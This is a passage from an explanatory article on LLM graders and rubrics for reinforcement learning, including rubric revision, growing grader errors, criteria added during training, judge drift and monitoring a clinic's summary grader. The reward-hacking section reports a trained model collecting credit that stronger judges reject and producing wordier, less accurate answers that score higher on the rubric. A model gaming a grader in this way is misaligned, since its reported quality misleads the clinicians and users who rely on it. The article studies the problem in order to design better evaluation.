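To repair the rubric, the researchers collected 200 votes from 20 people, four on each of 50 moments. They studied where the grader and the people agreed and disagreed, and concluded that people first judge how the conversation is going. The new rubric therefore makes the grader classify the conversation as, for example, productive, confused or stalled, and quote the evidence, before it looks at either option. The rubric also caps some scores. For example, a message that misdescribes the discussion can score at most 2 out of 5 for content. Kappa rose to 0.70.

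The researchers revised the rubric after studying those 50 moments and then measured agreement on the same moments. Their account of the grader mentions no separate test labels. The grader matched the panel wherever at least three of the four voters agreed, and all ten of its mismatches fell on moments where the panel was evenly split. The perfect record on the clear cases is weaker evidence because those cases helped shape the rubric. Even on fresh cases, 40 matches out of 50 would leave a range of 67 to 89 percent for raw agreement. The improvement over 0.29 is probably real, but 0.70 is likely too high.

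The finished playbook beat prompts written by experts in 61.4 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. That test used new conversations, but the judge was the same grader that had guided the learning. In a trial with 462 live conversations, participants reported less friction than in the earlier study with the expert prompts (1.42 instead of 1.60 on a five-point scale), but they rated the facilitator's contribution to productivity 0.30 points lower. The trial participants were more sceptical of AI facilitators to begin with, and adjusting for this reduced the productivity gap to about 0.2 points.

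The new facilitator spoke 25 percent less often, and the participants who were disappointed with it tended to be those it had done the least for. Liu and colleagues point out that their grader assessed each decision separately. Each decision to stay silent can be defensible even when together they leave a group without help for ten minutes. Better agreement on individual decisions would not have revealed this problem.

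#### Errors that grow during training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a grader's mistakes multiply during training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B graded the answers, and a panel of three stronger models checked the results.

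Before training began, GPT-4o-mini, as the grader, agreed with the panel on 83 percent of its verdicts on medical answers. The researchers then tracked the criteria for which the model being trained had just begun to earn credit. Early in training, all three panel members rejected 39 percent of these new credits, and by the end they rejected 65 percent. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The most common grading mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a compound criterion, which is another reason to split criteria joined by "and" before using them for training.

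Problems remained even with a better grader. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86 percent of questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78 percent when it judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much wordier. About 90 percent of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and very little went to penalties for faults. The panel's preferences are no substitute for a physician's, and each setting had only one training run. Still, the clinic would face the same risk if it trained on a rubric that rewards every mention of a medicine and never penalises an invented one.

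### Adding criteria during training

Nobody can list every fault in advance, particularly faults that training itself creates. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore let a model extend the rubric while training is under way. For each question, the procedure is:

1. The model in training and a comparison model both answer the question. The comparison model is either the untrained original or the version from the previous step.
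2. OpenAI's o3-mini looks at eight pairs of answers, one from each model, and lists differences that the rubric does not cover. It turns them into new criteria with positive weights. Every new criterion must come from something in one of the answers.
3. A model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers on the old and new criteria together. The weighted score serves as the reward, and training adjusts the model to earn more of it.

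The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way, starting from human-written rubrics. The table compares the results with those from training on fixed rubrics. The first column gives the score on new expert questions in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. AlpacaEval measures how often a model judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's, and GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

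| Rubric used in training | Expert questions | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Fixed, written by a model | 37.1 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| Fixed, written by people | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| Human, plus criteria from comparison with the original model | 41.4 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 37.6 |
| Human, plus criteria from comparison with the previous version | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

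The added criteria improved results on every measure. The expert questions are the most relevant test here because their rubrics contained only human criteria. Scores on them rose by about two points, but GPT-4.1-mini graded both the training and the test, so some of the gain could reflect that grader's mistakes. The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 after adjusting for length, which suggests that much of it came from longer answers. GPQA has fixed correct answers and needs no grader, but the 1.9-point gain there is fewer than four of its 198 questions.

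Adding criteria may matter more than comparing pairs of answers to write them. When o3-mini wrote new criteria from single answers, the score on expert questions was 40.9, nearly as high as with pairs, but accuracy on GPQA fell to 33.6.

The most common additions concerned transparent, reproducible reasoning, followed by practical feasibility and resistance to gaming the rubric. One addition meant to resist gaming rewards a response that "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration", which fixed rubrics tend to encourage. Many of the other additions are as general as the criteria models wrote for the dietitians' and teachers' prompts.

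#### Whether the rubric is still the expert's

One example in the paper shows how an added criterion can change what the expert asked for. A user has the chemical glyoxal in the lab and wants to make another compound from it. The human rubric gives 5 points for using glyoxal as the starting material. The added criterion gives 4 points for using glyoxal "unless a significant economic or safety advantage, with strong justification, is provided". A response that starts from something else previously earned no points for that choice, but can now earn 4 out of 9 if it strongly justifies such an advantage. The expert might welcome this exception or might think it ignores the user's request. Rezaei and colleagues do not report asking experts to review the additions.

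In the same example, the 13 added criteria carry 43 of the 94 positive points, so a model set nearly half of the points the answer could earn. One example can't show whether that share is typical. The higher scores on human rubrics suggest that the additions did not, on average, move the model away from the experts' criteria, but there could still be many exceptions like the one for glyoxal.

The paper's mathematical argument for the method has the same gap. It treats the true reward as a weighted sum of criteria, some in the rubric and some missing, and shows that

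error in the training step ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × total weight of the missing criteria,

where the square root measures how strongly the model's answers respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. But this holds only if the new criterion is one of the true ones, with about the right weight. A criterion that the expert would reject introduces an error of its own, which the formula leaves out.

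Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that letting criteria evolve with the model can create feedback loops and make the results depend on the evaluator. Human graders' criteria also drift, but a nurse who relaxes a criterion after reading thirty summaries has changed their mind and can be asked why. When a model relaxes a criterion during training, nobody responsible for the standard has chosen to change it.

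Rezaei and colleagues could not practically have had experts review every addition, since eight new criteria for each of 3,364 training questions makes about 27,000 in a single pass. The clinic has one rubric for all its calls, so the additions would probably form a short list. The nurse could approve each one before it counts towards the reward, and check most carefully any that add an exception to an existing criterion.

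### When to go back to the experts

A grader whose model and prompt stay the same can still come to agree less with people because the users, policies or cases have changed. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift". For example, if a clinic begins to take calls about newborns, a grader tested on calls about adults may not flag a summary that omits the baby's weight.

The table shows what different changes mean for the nurse's existing labels.

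| Change | Use of the old labels | New work for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or prompt writes the summaries | Limited, because the faults may differ | Label a sample of the new summaries |
| New callers or kinds of call | Good only for the old kinds | Label a sample of the new kinds |
| A new version of the grader | Good, if nobody tuned the grader on them | None at first: run the new version on the old test set |
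| New wording, same meaning | Good, on the same condition | Label fresh summaries if the old ones guided the rewording |
| New meaning | Out of date where the change applies | Relabel the summaries it could affect |

The evidence for relabelling after a change of model comes from Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained graders to pick the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem, using answers from older models that solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems. Every grader did worse on answers from newer models that solved 42 to 50 percent. This may be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, but retraining on the newer answers helped in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. The retrained graders did about as well as before on the older answers. Nearly all the graders also did worse on problems outside their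 training data. The study used small trained graders and problems with known answers, so a prompted grader at the clinic may be more or less robust.

A new version of the grader can be just as disruptive. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a system that selected the top 30 percent of research proposals by a grader's score. Replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 changed 59 percent of the selection, and the new version gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. The system still produced scores, so the problem could have gone unnoticed without a check on labelled cases.

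Rewording a grader's instructions to correct known failures can spoil cases it used to get right. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, the prompt was tuned with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the grader. Its weighted kappa with human labels was 0.56 on the tuning sample but 0.35 on the held-out sample. Kimi K3, using the same prompt, scored 0.71 on both. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that rubric edits that pass a benchmark check can also lower accuracy in another domain.

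#### A small sample every month

Some changes happen without notice, so the nurse should also label a random sample of, say, 50 summaries every month without seeing the grader's verdicts. At the error rates in the blocking example, the nurse and the grader would disagree on 11.5 percent of summaries, or about six of the 50. If the false failure rate doubled to 0.20, they would disagree on 21 percent, which is ten or eleven of the 50.

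If the clinic investigates whenever it finds 11 or more disagreements, it would notice the doubling in the first month about half the time. If it pools three months and investigates at 26 disagreements out of 150, it would notice the doubling nearly nine times in ten. Frequent checking also makes false alarms more likely. Even if nothing changed, twelve monthly checks would have about a one in four chance of raising at least one. *Who Drifted* uses "anytime-valid" tests, which keep the overall risk of a false alarm under a set limit no matter how often someone checks.

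A random sample of this size is nearly useless for detecting a loss of coverage because it contains only two or three bad summaries. If coverage fell by half, to 0.30, overall disagreement would rise only from 11.5 to 13 percent. The clinic needs a separate collection of bad summaries for this, and should add to it every month. With 40 of them, a grader with a coverage of 0.60 would catch about 24, and one with a coverage of 0.30 would catch about 12.

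These summaries have to come from outside the set that the grader failed, or the collection will contain only faults that the grader can already find. Sources include staff complaints and the corrections that doctors make before filing a summary. Both include only faults that somebody noticed, so the nurse should spend part of the monthly session on summaries that the grader passed and a second grader failed.
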